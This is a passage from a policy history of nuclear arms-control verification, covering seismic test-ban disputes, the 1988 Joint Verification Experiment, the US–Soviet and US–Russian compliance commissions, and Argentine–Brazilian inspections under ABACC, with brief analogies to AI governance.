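Barth, who used the verbatim records, found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it does not show that the scientists were dishonest. Hans Bethe, one of the best-known American supporters of a test ban, presented the cavity theory with Latter, who opposed a ban. Bethe had strong political reasons to find fault with the theory but evidently could not. Barth also found nothing in the records to suggest that the Soviets did not believe their own arguments.

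In a secret cable to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (*Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone*), Harold Brown reported that the Soviets accepted the cavity theory in private but denied it in the formal sessions. They had also offered to keep the 1958 earthquake numbers, although their own analysis implied far fewer earthquakes, and Brown saw this as proof that they did not take the analysis seriously. But the offer could also have been an attempt to save the treaty, and Brown had his own purposes. In the same cable he urged Washington to use the group's failure as a public justification for resuming tests.

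Later measurements showed errors in both delegations' estimates. A formula published in 1981 gives a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada a magnitude of 3.92, about halfway between the American and Soviet figures. Carl Romney, the Americans' leading seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s the number had turned out to be about zero.

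One reason is that the scientists of 1959 had looked almost entirely at the fastest seismic waves, which travel through the Earth's interior. The slower waves that travel along the surface are much weaker from an explosion than from an earthquake of similar magnitude. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) compares a Nevada explosion of magnitude 5.6 with a nearby earthquake of magnitude 5.7, whose surface waves were about ten times larger.

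The Soviet rules for inspection did no better. They would have classed Gnome, a three-kiloton device that the United States exploded in New Mexico in December 1961, as an earthquake. The estimated location was so far off that the real site lay outside the 200 square kilometres that inspectors could have searched. The estimated depth was about 130 kilometres, but the device was only roughly 350 metres down.

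The Americans underestimated how hard it would be to dig the cavities. Brown's cable mentioned a hole big enough for a 75-kiloton explosion that could be dug in as little as two years for under $20 million. The United States later planned a cavity for an explosion of only a tenth of a kiloton, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not begun the cavity.

The uncertainty was real, but each delegation interpreted it to suit its government. The Soviets wanted a treaty with few inspections and made detection look easy. The Americans mistrusted the Soviets and dwelt on what might go undetected. When less was at stake, the same countries' scientists could still agree. Time reported that in the summer of 1959 another working group took less than three weeks to recommend a system for detecting tests far out in space. The system relied on satellites and needed no inspectors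 in Siberia.

### The joint experiments that never took place

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning only underground tests above magnitude 4.75 and doing joint seismic research so that the limit could be lowered later. The Soviets accepted the limit and the research in March, on condition that both sides also suspended smaller tests. The obvious next step was to set off explosions of known size and let everyone record them.

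That month the Soviets had fired 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, in Central Asia, and reported signals as strong as those of a five-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. Latter refused to believe it because "they have not given any confirmatory details". The report was probably right, since Richards and Zavales would now expect a magnitude of about 4.5 for both explosions. It was early evidence that an explosion of a given size makes a bigger signal in Soviet Central Asia than in Nevada, but American scientists could dismiss it because none of them had been there.

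The United States offered to let the Soviets watch its nuclear research explosions. Under the rules in the State Department's *Talking Paper*, observers could see how the devices were placed and fired, but not their internal design. The Soviets suspected that the Americans would use these explosions to develop weapons, and the Pentagon did plan to study weapons effects at the same time. The two sides never agreed on safeguards, and the Americans postponed the explosions indefinitely.

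After that the negotiators mostly haggled over the number of inspections. In 1961 the Americans wanted 20 a year in the Soviet Union and the Soviets offered three. By the winter of 1962–63 President Kennedy had come down to eight to ten, while Khrushchev offered two or three. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal. It set up no inspectorate and no commission of the kind that later arms treaties had.

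### One magnitude and two yields

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. They could not ratify it until they agreed on how to verify compliance, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Meanwhile, American officials estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic recordings made outside the country, and some accused Moscow of exceeding the limit.

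The estimates depended on a formula of the same form as the two from 1959:

m = a + b log Y

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that seismologists work out from explosions of known yield. To get the yield from a magnitude, one turns the formula round:

Y = 10^((m − a)/b)

The constants vary by test site. For Nevada, Richards and Zavales give a = 3.92 and b = 0.81. For the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, they give a = 4.45 and b = 0.75. Suppose that stations around the world record a Soviet test at magnitude 6.0. With the Nevada constants, (6.0 − 3.92)/0.81 is 2.57, and 10 to that power is about 370 kilotons, far above the legal limit. With the Semipalatinsk constants, (6.0 − 4.45)/0.75 is 2.07, which gives about 117 kilotons, well below the limit.

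The National Research Council quotes constants from another study that give much the same result, about 300 kilotons for Nevada and 103 for Semipalatinsk. The Council attributes the difference between the sites partly to how well the rock around a bomb turns its energy into seismic waves, and partly to the upper mantle, which weakens waves from Nevada more. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya, 1964-1976* puts the gap in magnitude between Nevada and another Soviet site at about 0.35, and describes the gap for Kazakhstan as nearly identical. An analyst who ignored a gap of that size would overestimate a Soviet yield by a factor of about 2.7.

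Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that this mistake caused the accusations of cheating. The United States had declassified enough of its own yields to establish the constants for Nevada, but American analysts had to infer those for Semipalatinsk. Anyone who distrusted Moscow could therefore doubt the correction that cleared it of cheating.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

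According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Reagan administration insisted on measuring every Soviet test above 50 kilotons on site with an American system called CORRTEX. CORRTEX uses a hydrodynamic method, measuring how fast the shock wave spreads through the rock close to the bomb. Technicians lower a cable into a nearby hole, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it advances. Electrical pulses sent down the cable show how quickly it is getting shorter. A larger bomb drives a faster shock wave, so the technicians can work out the yield without using seismic magnitude.

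In 1987 specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats resolve the dispute. They proposed comparing the methods on real explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to the idea at their summit that December, and their foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow in 1988.

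The first explosion, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Teams from both countries worked at both sites. Each country measured both explosions with its own hydrodynamic equipment, so neither had to trust the other's instruments or its word about the size of the explosions.

Seismologists could now test their method against the measurements that American technicians had just made on site. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons from its seismic waves, using constants they had worked out beforehand. This was very close to the hydrodynamic results, and it supported their earlier view that Soviet tests had kept to the treaty. By the Semipalatinsk formula above, 113 kilotons corresponds to a magnitude of almost exactly 6.0. An analyst using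 the Nevada constants would have reported about 360 kilotons for the same explosion.

Critics of the administration saw its demand for CORRTEX as political. They thought seismology was already good enough. A cable in the ground can only measure a test the host has announced, so it would do little to police a complete ban. The administration had also said it would negotiate further limits on testing only after ratification. If Moscow refused to let foreigners into its test site, the United States could go on testing and blame the Soviets for the delay.

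Reagan replied that the two explosions had shown CORRTEX to be effective and "nonintrusive", and that the Soviets should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). "Nonintrusive" understated the intrusion, since the method brought a rival's technicians to a nuclear test site. But Washington had a technical case for it, because seismic estimates were uncertain. Sykes and Ekstrom gave theirs an uncertainty factor of 1.28, meaning there was about a two in three chance that the true yield lay between 88 and 145 kilotons. For a test at exactly 150 kilotons, the legal limit, the same range would run from 117 to 192, so a legal test could easily have looked like a violation. The close match at Semipalatinsk suggests that the critics were right about seismology, but without the CORRTEX cables they could not have proved it to people who doubted the constants.

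The comparison allowed the two governments to agree on a verification protocol, and the treaty came into force in 1990, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. The experiment settled a years-long argument about magnitudes because both countries had measured the result for themselves.

A joint calibration of this kind works only if both governments want an answer. In 1960 the American and Soviet governments had agreed in principle to joint research, and their scientists understood what they needed to measure, but each government chose to go without the data rather than accept the other's conditions. By 1988 both wanted the treaty ratified, and the Americans let Soviet technicians into Nevada in return for their own access to Semipalatinsk. The question was also unusually well suited to an experiment, because the treaty already set the limit at 150 kilotons.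 The scientists only had to measure a yield, whereas in 1959 they also had to decide how much undetected cheating a treaty could tolerate.

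## American and Russian treaty commissions

The Joint Verification Experiment happened once, but the United States and the Soviet Union used permanent commissions to handle routine disputes about treaty compliance. They set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 and the Special Verification Commission under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles. After the Soviet collapse, the United States and Russia added the Bilateral Consultative Commission under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. All three commissions met in private, each government chose its own members, and none could adopt anything that one side opposed.

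### The Standing Consultative Commission

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each country's defences against long-range missiles, so that neither could hope to escape retaliation for a nuclear attack. A companion pact, the Interim Agreement, stopped both from building more launchers for such missiles. The ABM Treaty provided for no inspectors. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and sensors, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. If a satellite detected something odd, either side could ask about it in the commission.

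The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* allowed the Standing Consultative Commission to "consider" questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The parties supplied information only "on a voluntary basis". The commission could also write procedures for dismantling surplus weapons and discuss amendments. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972), each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and as many staff as it wanted. The commission had to meet at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session.

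The regulations that the Standing Consultative Commission adopted in 1973 run to nine short paragraphs. The commissioners took turns chairing and could publish their proceedings only if both agreed. The regulations contain no voting rule, no deadline and no provision for an outsider to settle disagreements.

The members knew the subject. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, had worked on foreign missiles and space programmes at the CIA for fourteen years, and his Soviet counterpart was a general. But neither man could commit his government on his own. According to a Pentagon paper attached to Connor's *SALT Compliance* (1976), a small group of officials on the American side studied the intelligence, a more senior panel reviewed anything important or disputed, and the President decided whether to raise a question with the commission. The President's instructions then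 controlled what the American members said. The commission did not investigate, or issue findings like those the scientists in Geneva had tried to write. The two sides exchanged explanations, and each government decided whether it was satisfied.

Graybeal and his successor, Robert Buchheim, defended the privacy rule at a secret hearing in September 1979, later published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Graybeal said that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders could declare it a violation. He added that the rule gave neither commissioner a veto if Washington decided to publish. The Soviets took a stricter view and complained in the commission about American press reports in early 1975, and again in 1978 after the United States released a paper on the disputes.

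### The disputes of the 1970s

In 1973 the United States noticed that the Soviets were building silos of a new design at their missile bases. If the silos were for missiles, they broke the Interim Agreement. Moscow said they were bunkers for launch crews and equipment. According to the Pentagon paper, the Americans believed this by January 1976 but feared that the Soviets might later convert the silos for missiles. There could eventually be about 150 of them. The Americans had found no feature that ruled out conversion, and the Soviets would not change the design. Washington closed the matter in early 1977 because the silos were being used as control centres, but it kept watching them. A cluster that runs only inference today raises the same difficulty, since its owner could use it for training next year.

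Another dispute concerned the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. The ABM Treaty forbade either side to test such radars "in an ABM mode", which the Americans took to include tracking a ballistic missile as it came down. In 1973 and 1974 they detected what seemed to be an SA-5 radar doing this, and they raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission in February 1975. The Soviets denied testing any air-defence radar in this way and said they had used the radar only as a measuring instrument, which the treaty allowed. The signals stopped that month, and by the spring both sides considered the matter settled, though the Americans still did not know whether the Soviets had been taking measurements or collecting data for a missile defence. The dispute did lead to a clearer rule on the use of air-defence radars at test ranges, in a later understanding reached in the commission.

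Some disputes were simpler. In 1976 the Soviets fell behind in dismantling old missile launchers, which they had to do before replacing them with new submarines. Before the Americans could raise the subject, the Soviets admitted that 41 launchers were not fully dismantled. They promised to finish by 1 June and to send no more of the new submarines on sea trials until then, and they kept both promises. When the Soviets questioned how the United States had dismantled an ABM site in Montana, the Americans showed them before-and-after photographs.

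Graybeal considered one Soviet complaint legitimate. From 1973 the Americans covered some of their Minuteman missile silos with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet while working on them. The Americans said the shelters kept out the weather, but the Soviets objected that they also hid the silos from satellites. In 1977 the Americans cut the size of the shelters by almost half, which did not satisfy Moscow. They stopped using them in May 1979, without ever accepting that the shelters had broken the agreement.

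The commission could not settle the argument over the SS-19, a new Soviet missile with about 50 per cent more volume than the one it replaced, because the two governments had never agreed on what counted as a "heavy" missile. The Interim Agreement forbade converting silos for "light" missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the Soviets had refused to define the term. The Americans had then announced their own definition, and the Soviets had made clear that they disagreed with it. When the Americans raised the SS-19 in 1975, the Soviets replied that the negotiators had dealt with the subject in 1972. The commissioners referred the question to the negotiators of the next treaty, SALT II, who agreed on a definition by weight.

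Most of this history comes from the State Department and from officials who were then helping to present SALT II to the Senate, and both had reason to make the commission look effective. A critic quoted in *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a 1978 press report, called the department's earlier account "a real whitewash". The Pentagon also had critics in mind when it drafted its paper for Congress, but it did so before several of the disputes had ended. Its paper gives much the same facts and openly describes what the Americans did not know.

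Graybeal warned the senators against making the settlement of one compliance question depend on another. He thought the commission should judge each on its merits. Both governments ignored this advice in the 1980s.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The ABM Treaty let each country build new radars for early warning of a missile attack, but only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". Besides warning of an attack, a radar deep inside the country can help direct interceptors that defend the interior, which the treaty was meant to prevent.

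The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 450 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced north-east across Soviet territory. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report on a classified American paper, gives these details and describes how the American commissioner had raised the radar with his Soviet counterpart.

The Soviets replied that the radar would track objects in space. If true, this made it legal, because an agreed statement attached to the treaty exempted large radars built for that purpose, wherever they stood. When the Soviets had asked in the 1970s about a new radar on Shemya Island, Alaska, and two others in Massachusetts and California, the Americans had likewise replied that space tracking was among their functions. Both sides could agree on where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood and which way it faced, but they disagreed about its purpose,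 and until the Soviets switched it on they could go on claiming that it was for tracking satellites.

The commission made no headway on the radar. In December 1986 a British minister told Parliament that the Americhad raised it on various occasions and had received no satisfactory reply (UK Parliament, 1986). Some members of the Reagan administration wanted to abolish the commission. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, called it "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and added, "The problem is violations." The commission still continued other work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms 'Understandings'*, the two governments announced in June 1985, with the radar still in dispute, that they had signed two understandings there, one on the ABM Treaty and one on reducing the risk of nuclear war.

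At least some Soviet officials knew that their government's explanation was false and accepted the American reading, while Soviet representatives continued to deny it. In an internal note of 24 December 1986, Katayev (1986), a Soviet official, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty's rule on location, because its antenna faced inward to cover the north-east, from which missiles might come. He also recorded that the Soviets had given the Americans "numerous explanations" about space.

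In September 1987 the Soviets let three Democratic congressmen, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, visit the Krasnoyarsk radar. The invitation came through contacts between Soviet scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and did not involve the commission. The visitors, who included a physicist and an engineer, spent almost four hours there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk*. Downey said that they had set a precedent for verification. The State Department welcomed the openness but said that such tours were "no substitute for effective verification", the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. The department had a point, since the Soviets had decided who came and when, but the commission had not got any American inside the radar in four years.

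### Conditions for tearing it down

By then the Soviets wanted something in return, and they first demanded that the United States dismantle its radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The Soviet paper *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* argued that Thule was a large new radar outside American territory, a charge based on the same treaty article as the American one. In July 1988 Moscow dropped that demand, at least in public. It offered to dismantle Krasnoyarsk if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, and said that it had halted construction the previous October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

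The Americans refused to make concessions in return for the removal of a radar they considered illegal. Their instructions for the treaty's five-yearly review in August 1988, set out in the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, were to seek the radar's dismantling without negotiating on the outstanding issues. After the review, the U.S. government (1988) complained that the Soviets would not correct their violations without linking this to "unacceptable demands". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the U.S. government also set a condition of its own, declaring new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the radar was gone, and that it might declare a "material breach", which would give it legal grounds to leave the treaty.

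In private the two sides were closer to agreement. Ifft (1988), in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, reported that Viktor Karpov, the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert and a former Soviet deputy commissioner, had begun the review by offering to tear down the radar in exchange for a joint statement. A later memorandum to Secretary of State George Shultz, the U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, listed solutions that Shultz had discussed with Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister. It considered the most plausible to be that the Soviets would dismantle the radar and salvage some of their investment for other uses, while the two governments issued a statement about the treaty. The Soviets also proposed turning the station into an international space centre. Ministers and their senior staff conducted these talks,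 and the commission had no authority to offer a joint statement or a new use for the building.

In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote to President Bush that he would dismantle the radar station without conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation" of the treaty and that the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) adds a reason for the change, reporting that he also told the parliament the radar had made Washington wary of signing further arms agreements. Demolition had begun by May 1990, nearly seven years after the Americans found the radar.

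The American refusal to sign a new treaty probably mattered more than anything said in the commission. Deadlock in the commission did the Soviets no harm and let them continue building, whereas the refusal was holding up a treaty on strategic weapons that Gorbachev wanted. The Senate made the threat more believable by voting 93 to 2 in February 1987 for a resolution that demanded the radar's dismantling (White House, 1987). But earlier Soviet leaders might have accepted the delay. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze were also repudiating much else that those leaders had done, including the invasion of Afghanistan, which Shevardnadze condemned in the same speech.

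### The Special Verification Commission and the 9M729

The INF Treaty gave its commission a stronger mandate, at least on paper. The Special Verification Commission was to "resolve" compliance questions rather than only consider them, and to agree on measures to improve how the treaty worked. It had to meet whenever either party asked, but there was no minimum number of sessions. When the United States called one in November 2016, the commission had not met for 13 years, according to Reif's *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (2016). The Russian news agency TASS put the gap at 16 years in *New US sanctions likely to derail SVC's meeting on INF Treaty* (2017). Membership had also grown, as Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent delegations alongside the Americans and Russians, according to the U.S. State Department's *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16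 in Geneva* (2016).

The dispute was about the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 kilometres up to intermediate range. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that Russia had tested a banned missile, and in early 2017 a senior American officer said that Russia had begun to deploy it. According to the U.S. State Department (2018), Russia denied that any such missile existed until the Americans published its Russian name. Russia then acknowledged the 9M729 but said that it could not fly farther than 500 kilometres, and refused to give any more information about its capability or test history.

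The Americans did not publish their evidence either. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) notes that the official report accusing Russia did not share the details behind the charge. Washington presumably wanted to protect its sources, a concern that Graybeal had ranked above informing the public. But withholding the evidence made it easier for Russia to deny the charge and harder for other countries to judge who was right. Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty with its missile defences and drones, according to the Arms Control Association.

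Between 2014 and the end of 2018, the United States convened five meetings of technical experts on the 9M729 missile. Two were sessions of the commission, in November 2016 and December 2017. The Congressional Research Service reported that both sides raised complaints at the first session and resolved none of them. Shortly before the second, the Trump administration announced economic penalties for the missile's makers and research on an American intermediate-range missile. The treaty allowed such research as long as it involved no test flights. The second session went ahead, although Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, had warned that new sanctions might derail it. The parties affirmed that the treaty remained important, but no progress was evident, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Sets INF Response Strategy*.

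An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that, if the missile's range did not exceed 500 kilometres, Russia should show this, and that American and Russian officials could work out in the commission how to do it. The experts would only have had to take a measurement, as in 1988. But if the Americans were right about the missile, Russia had reason to refuse, because an honest demonstration would prove them right, while refusing let Russia keep both the missile and its denial. The United States had less and less reason to wait. The treaty ended in 2019 without any measurement that both sides accepted.

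### The Bilateral Consultative Commission

New START allowed inspections, and its Bilateral Consultative Commission dealt with problems in carrying out and verifying the treaty. Inspections stopped in 2020, and by late 2022 the commission's main business was how to restart them. It had last met in Geneva in October 2021, according to Bloomberg (2022). Russia no longer regarded Switzerland as neutral because the Swiss had joined the sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the two sides arranged to meet in Cairo from 29 November to 6 December 2022.

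Russia called off the session on 28 November, the day before it was due to begin. According to PBS, Ryabkov said that the Americans wanted to talk only about resuming inspections and would not discuss how the treaty counted weapons. This could have been a genuine grievance, since a commission that discusses only one side's questions is of little use to the other. *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (Bugos, 2022) reports that he also cited political reasons, including the war in Ukraine, and said that arms control was not "immune" to world events. According to The Washington Times (2022), he conceded that the unfinished agenda was perhaps "some technicality" and said that the decision "was made on the political level".

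Ryabkov's remarks are unusually open evidence of linkage. Both sides' demands in the Krasnoyarsk dispute concerned radars and nuclear weapons, whereas the war in Ukraine had nothing to do with counting warheads or admitting inspectors. Ryabkov did not name a concession that would bring Russia to Cairo, and his government described the session as postponed. The United States said it was ready to reschedule at the earliest possible date. But Russia gave up little by staying away, since inspections had already halted and missing the session left each country's bases closed to the other's inspectors.

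The following January, Pifer (2023) wrote in *How the war in Ukraine hinders US-Russian nuclear arms control* that the wider dialogue on nuclear stability was also in limbo. Inspections had still not resumed, and the treaty was due to expire in 2026.

### Ambiguity and deliberate breach

The commissions failed in the disputes that mattered most. They did not stop the Soviets from building the Krasnoyarsk radar, establish the range of the 9M729 missile or get inspectors back into nuclear bases. A critic could add that their successes in the 1970s mostly concerned minor matters such as nets, shelters and late paperwork.

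Their defenders answer that these bodies were not meant to convict a government of cheating. The Standing Consultative Commission had a mandate to consider ambiguous situations, and it resolved many that might otherwise have strengthened demands to abandon the treaties. Perle also distinguished ambiguities from violations, but he drew the opposite conclusion. Defenders can also cite Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, which argues that the first Reagan administration played down the commission and failed to use it to resolve disputes, while public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion there harder.

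The defence is mostly right about the 1970s, but it is much easier to tell ambiguity from breach afterwards. In 1983 the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar was the sort of question that the treaty sent to the commission. The treaty allowed radars for tracking satellites but not inland radars for early warning, and the Soviets said they were building a satellite-tracking radar. The Americans had good reason to disbelieve them, but they had also suspected the silos of 1973, and the Soviet explanation for those turned out to be true. If a body handles only honest misunderstandings, someone else has to decide which disputes qualify.

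The INF Treaty directed its commission to "resolve" disputes, a stronger verb than in the predecessor's mandate, but gave it no more power to do so. The stronger wording made no difference because the commission could not demand test records or send anyone to look at the disputed missile without Russian consent.

The commissions had more success when the suspected government had little to lose by giving way. The Soviets could easily switch off an SA-5 radar or remove a net, and the Americans could replace a large shelter with a smaller one. Because the commission worked in private, each could more easily do so while insisting that it had done nothing wrong. Giving way over Krasnoyarsk required the Soviets to demolish a building 30 storeys high, and giving way over the 9M729 would have required Russia to scrap a missile that it was already deploying. By the time the commissions took up these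 last two cases, the money was spent or the weapons were in the field, and a private explanation was no longer much use to either side.

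## Nuclear inspectors in Argentina and Brazil, and the failed commission in Korea

The American and Soviet commissioners under the ABM Treaty could question each other but had no right to inspect sites. In the early 1990s, two other pairs of rivals each set up a joint body that was supposed to carry out inspections. Argentina and Brazil founded theirs in July 1991, and it carried out 119 inspections in 2025. North and South Korea launched theirs in March 1992, but it never carried out any.

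### The Brazilian-Argentine agency

Argentina and Brazil were long-standing rivals in nuclear technology, but their nuclear officials began working together before their governments were on good terms. Dunlap's *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* finds that they made unexpected progress towards technical cooperation in the 1970s, a decade usually remembered as acrimonious. Civilian governments took over in both countries in the 1980s and issued a series of joint declarations on nuclear policy. In November 1990, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the two countries created a common accounting system for nuclear material, began reciprocal inspections and opened talks with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate.

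Argentina and Brazil founded an institution to run the system only after that. Their agreement of 18 July 1991 to use nuclear energy solely for peaceful purposes established the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

ABACC's governing commission, which sets guidelines and supervises the work, has two members from each country. It holds three routine sessions a year, according to LAS-ANS (2019), the Latin American section of the American Nuclear Society. ABACC (2016) lists Argentina's members in 2004 as a senior foreign ministry official and the head of the nuclear regulator. One could speak for the government and the other understood the plants, a combination that the American and Chinese AI talks have so far lacked. Neither country can outvote the other, so the commission could in principle deadlock as the Soviet-American ones did.

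According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), six Argentines and six Brazilians run the secretariat. The secretary and deputy secretary, one from each country, swap roles every year. Each government nominates inspectors from its own nuclear industry, the commission appoints them, and the secretariat calls them up for particular missions rather than employing them permanently. Inspectors from each country inspect only the other country's facilities.

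This rule gives each country inspectors who know the industry and have a national interest in inspecting thoroughly. It also makes obstruction risky, because a government that delays the other's inspectors can expect the same treatment. But an inspector returns to a job in an industry that might profit from what he has seen, and AI companies have the same worry about outside evaluators. He may also be lenient with a plant whose engineers will soon inspect his own.

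In 2024 ABACC called up 55 of its 100 inspectors. They carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and made 61 further visits to check that facilities matched their declared designs. The work took 387 inspector-days in Brazil and 156 in Argentina. Brazil was moving spent fuel from its Angra 2 reactor into dry storage that year, which required inspectors to be there almost continuously from April to September. For 2025, ABACC reports 98 inspectors and 75 facilities under safeguards monitoring.

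Much of the work is bookkeeping. For accounting purposes, ABACC divides the nuclear sites into "material balance areas" and does the same sum for each:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a store begins the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 50 and ships 40. It should hold 110. If inspectors find 109.7, then 0.3 kilograms are unaccounted for. The gap could be measurement error if the measurements are accurate only to within half a kilogram, but someone has to explain it if they are accurate to within a tenth.

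The IAEA must state its own technical conclusions as an amount of nuclear material unaccounted for, with the limits of accuracy, under the four-party treaty reproduced in Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991). A country's own experts can sign such a figure without accusing anyone. The parties also agree on where and how to measure before the inspectors arrive. In Geneva in 1959, by contrast, the scientists argued over which readings to count after they had seen them.

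### The four-party agreement

When two neighbours share an inspection body, other countries may worry that the two will agree to overlook each other's cheating. Argentina, Brazil and ABACC therefore signed an agreement with the IAEA in December 1991, which came into force in March 1994. The IAEA takes its own measurements and checks ABACC's findings. The two agencies coordinate their inspections and share equipment, but each must draw independent conclusions, according to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries in 2024.

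The treaty also has rules for dealing with obstruction. Argentina and Brazil may object to a particular IAEA inspector, and the IAEA must then propose another. If they refuse so often that inspections suffer, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member governments. The Board can also call on ABACC or either state to take urgent action "without delay", even while the parties are still disputing what the treaty requires.

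If the Board finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons, it may report the case under the IAEA's statute, which provides for reports to the UN Security Council. The Board does not have to show that material was diverted, so a state that keeps inspectors out risks the same report as a state caught diverting material. The Soviet Union faced no such risk over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

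Any party can take most other disputes to a panel of five arbitrators. The two states and ABACC choose two, the IAEA chooses two, and those four elect a chairman. If either side fails to name its arbitrators within thirty days, the other may ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint them. Three votes decide the case, and the decision binds all parties. A state cannot use arbitration to contest the Board's finding that verification has failed, so it can't stall that way.

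These provisions are limited because the Board "may" report but does not have to, and what happens next depends on governments with their own interests. ABACC's secretariat found no evidence in 2024 that either country had broken its commitments, and Brazil (2026) told a UN conference that the IAEA had consistently found no diversion of declared material. So nobody knows how the four commissioners would respond if an Argentine inspector reported that Brazilian uranium was missing.

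### The dispute over the centrifuges at Resende

The hardest public test came in 2004, at a uranium enrichment plant that Brazil was building at Resende, west of Rio de Janeiro. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Brazil planned to enrich to 5 per cent for its power stations, according to Agência Brasil's *Foreign Ministry releases note uranium plant and refutes comparison rogue states* (2004). The spinning machines that do this, called centrifuges, can also enrich uranium for a bomb. Inspectors therefore want to be sure that no extra pipe draws material off or sends it back through the centrifuges.

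IAEA inspectors who visited that spring found parts of the plant and its equipment hidden from view. According to the Arms Control Association, Brazil said that its centrifuges were up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors could steal the design if inspectors saw them. Brazil offered to let inspectors test the uranium going in and coming out, and the surrounding area, but the IAEA wanted to see more of the machines.

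Brazil may also have been secretive because its centrifuge design came from abroad. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes persistent rumours that Brazil had covertly obtained the design from the European company Urenco or from Pakistan. The science minister insisted that the technology was "100 percent Brazilian". If the rumours were true, Brazil had something embarrassing to hide even if it never diverted any uranium. But an inspector who cannot see behind a screen cannot tell whether it hides a foreign design or evidence of diversion.

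Brazil and the IAEA settled by narrowing what the inspectors needed to see. On 19 October Brazil reportedly showed them only the centrifuges' pipes and valves. They returned in November to verify the plant's design. The science minister then announced that the plant would start up by the end of the year, while an IAEA spokeswoman said the agency was still assessing how to inspect it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*. Late that month the two sides had not yet agreed on how often inspectors would visit or how many samples they would take, according to Agência Brasil's *Uranium enrichment tests will get underway Brazil December* (2004). The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reported that the IAEA then accepted an inspection plan, ending the dispute.

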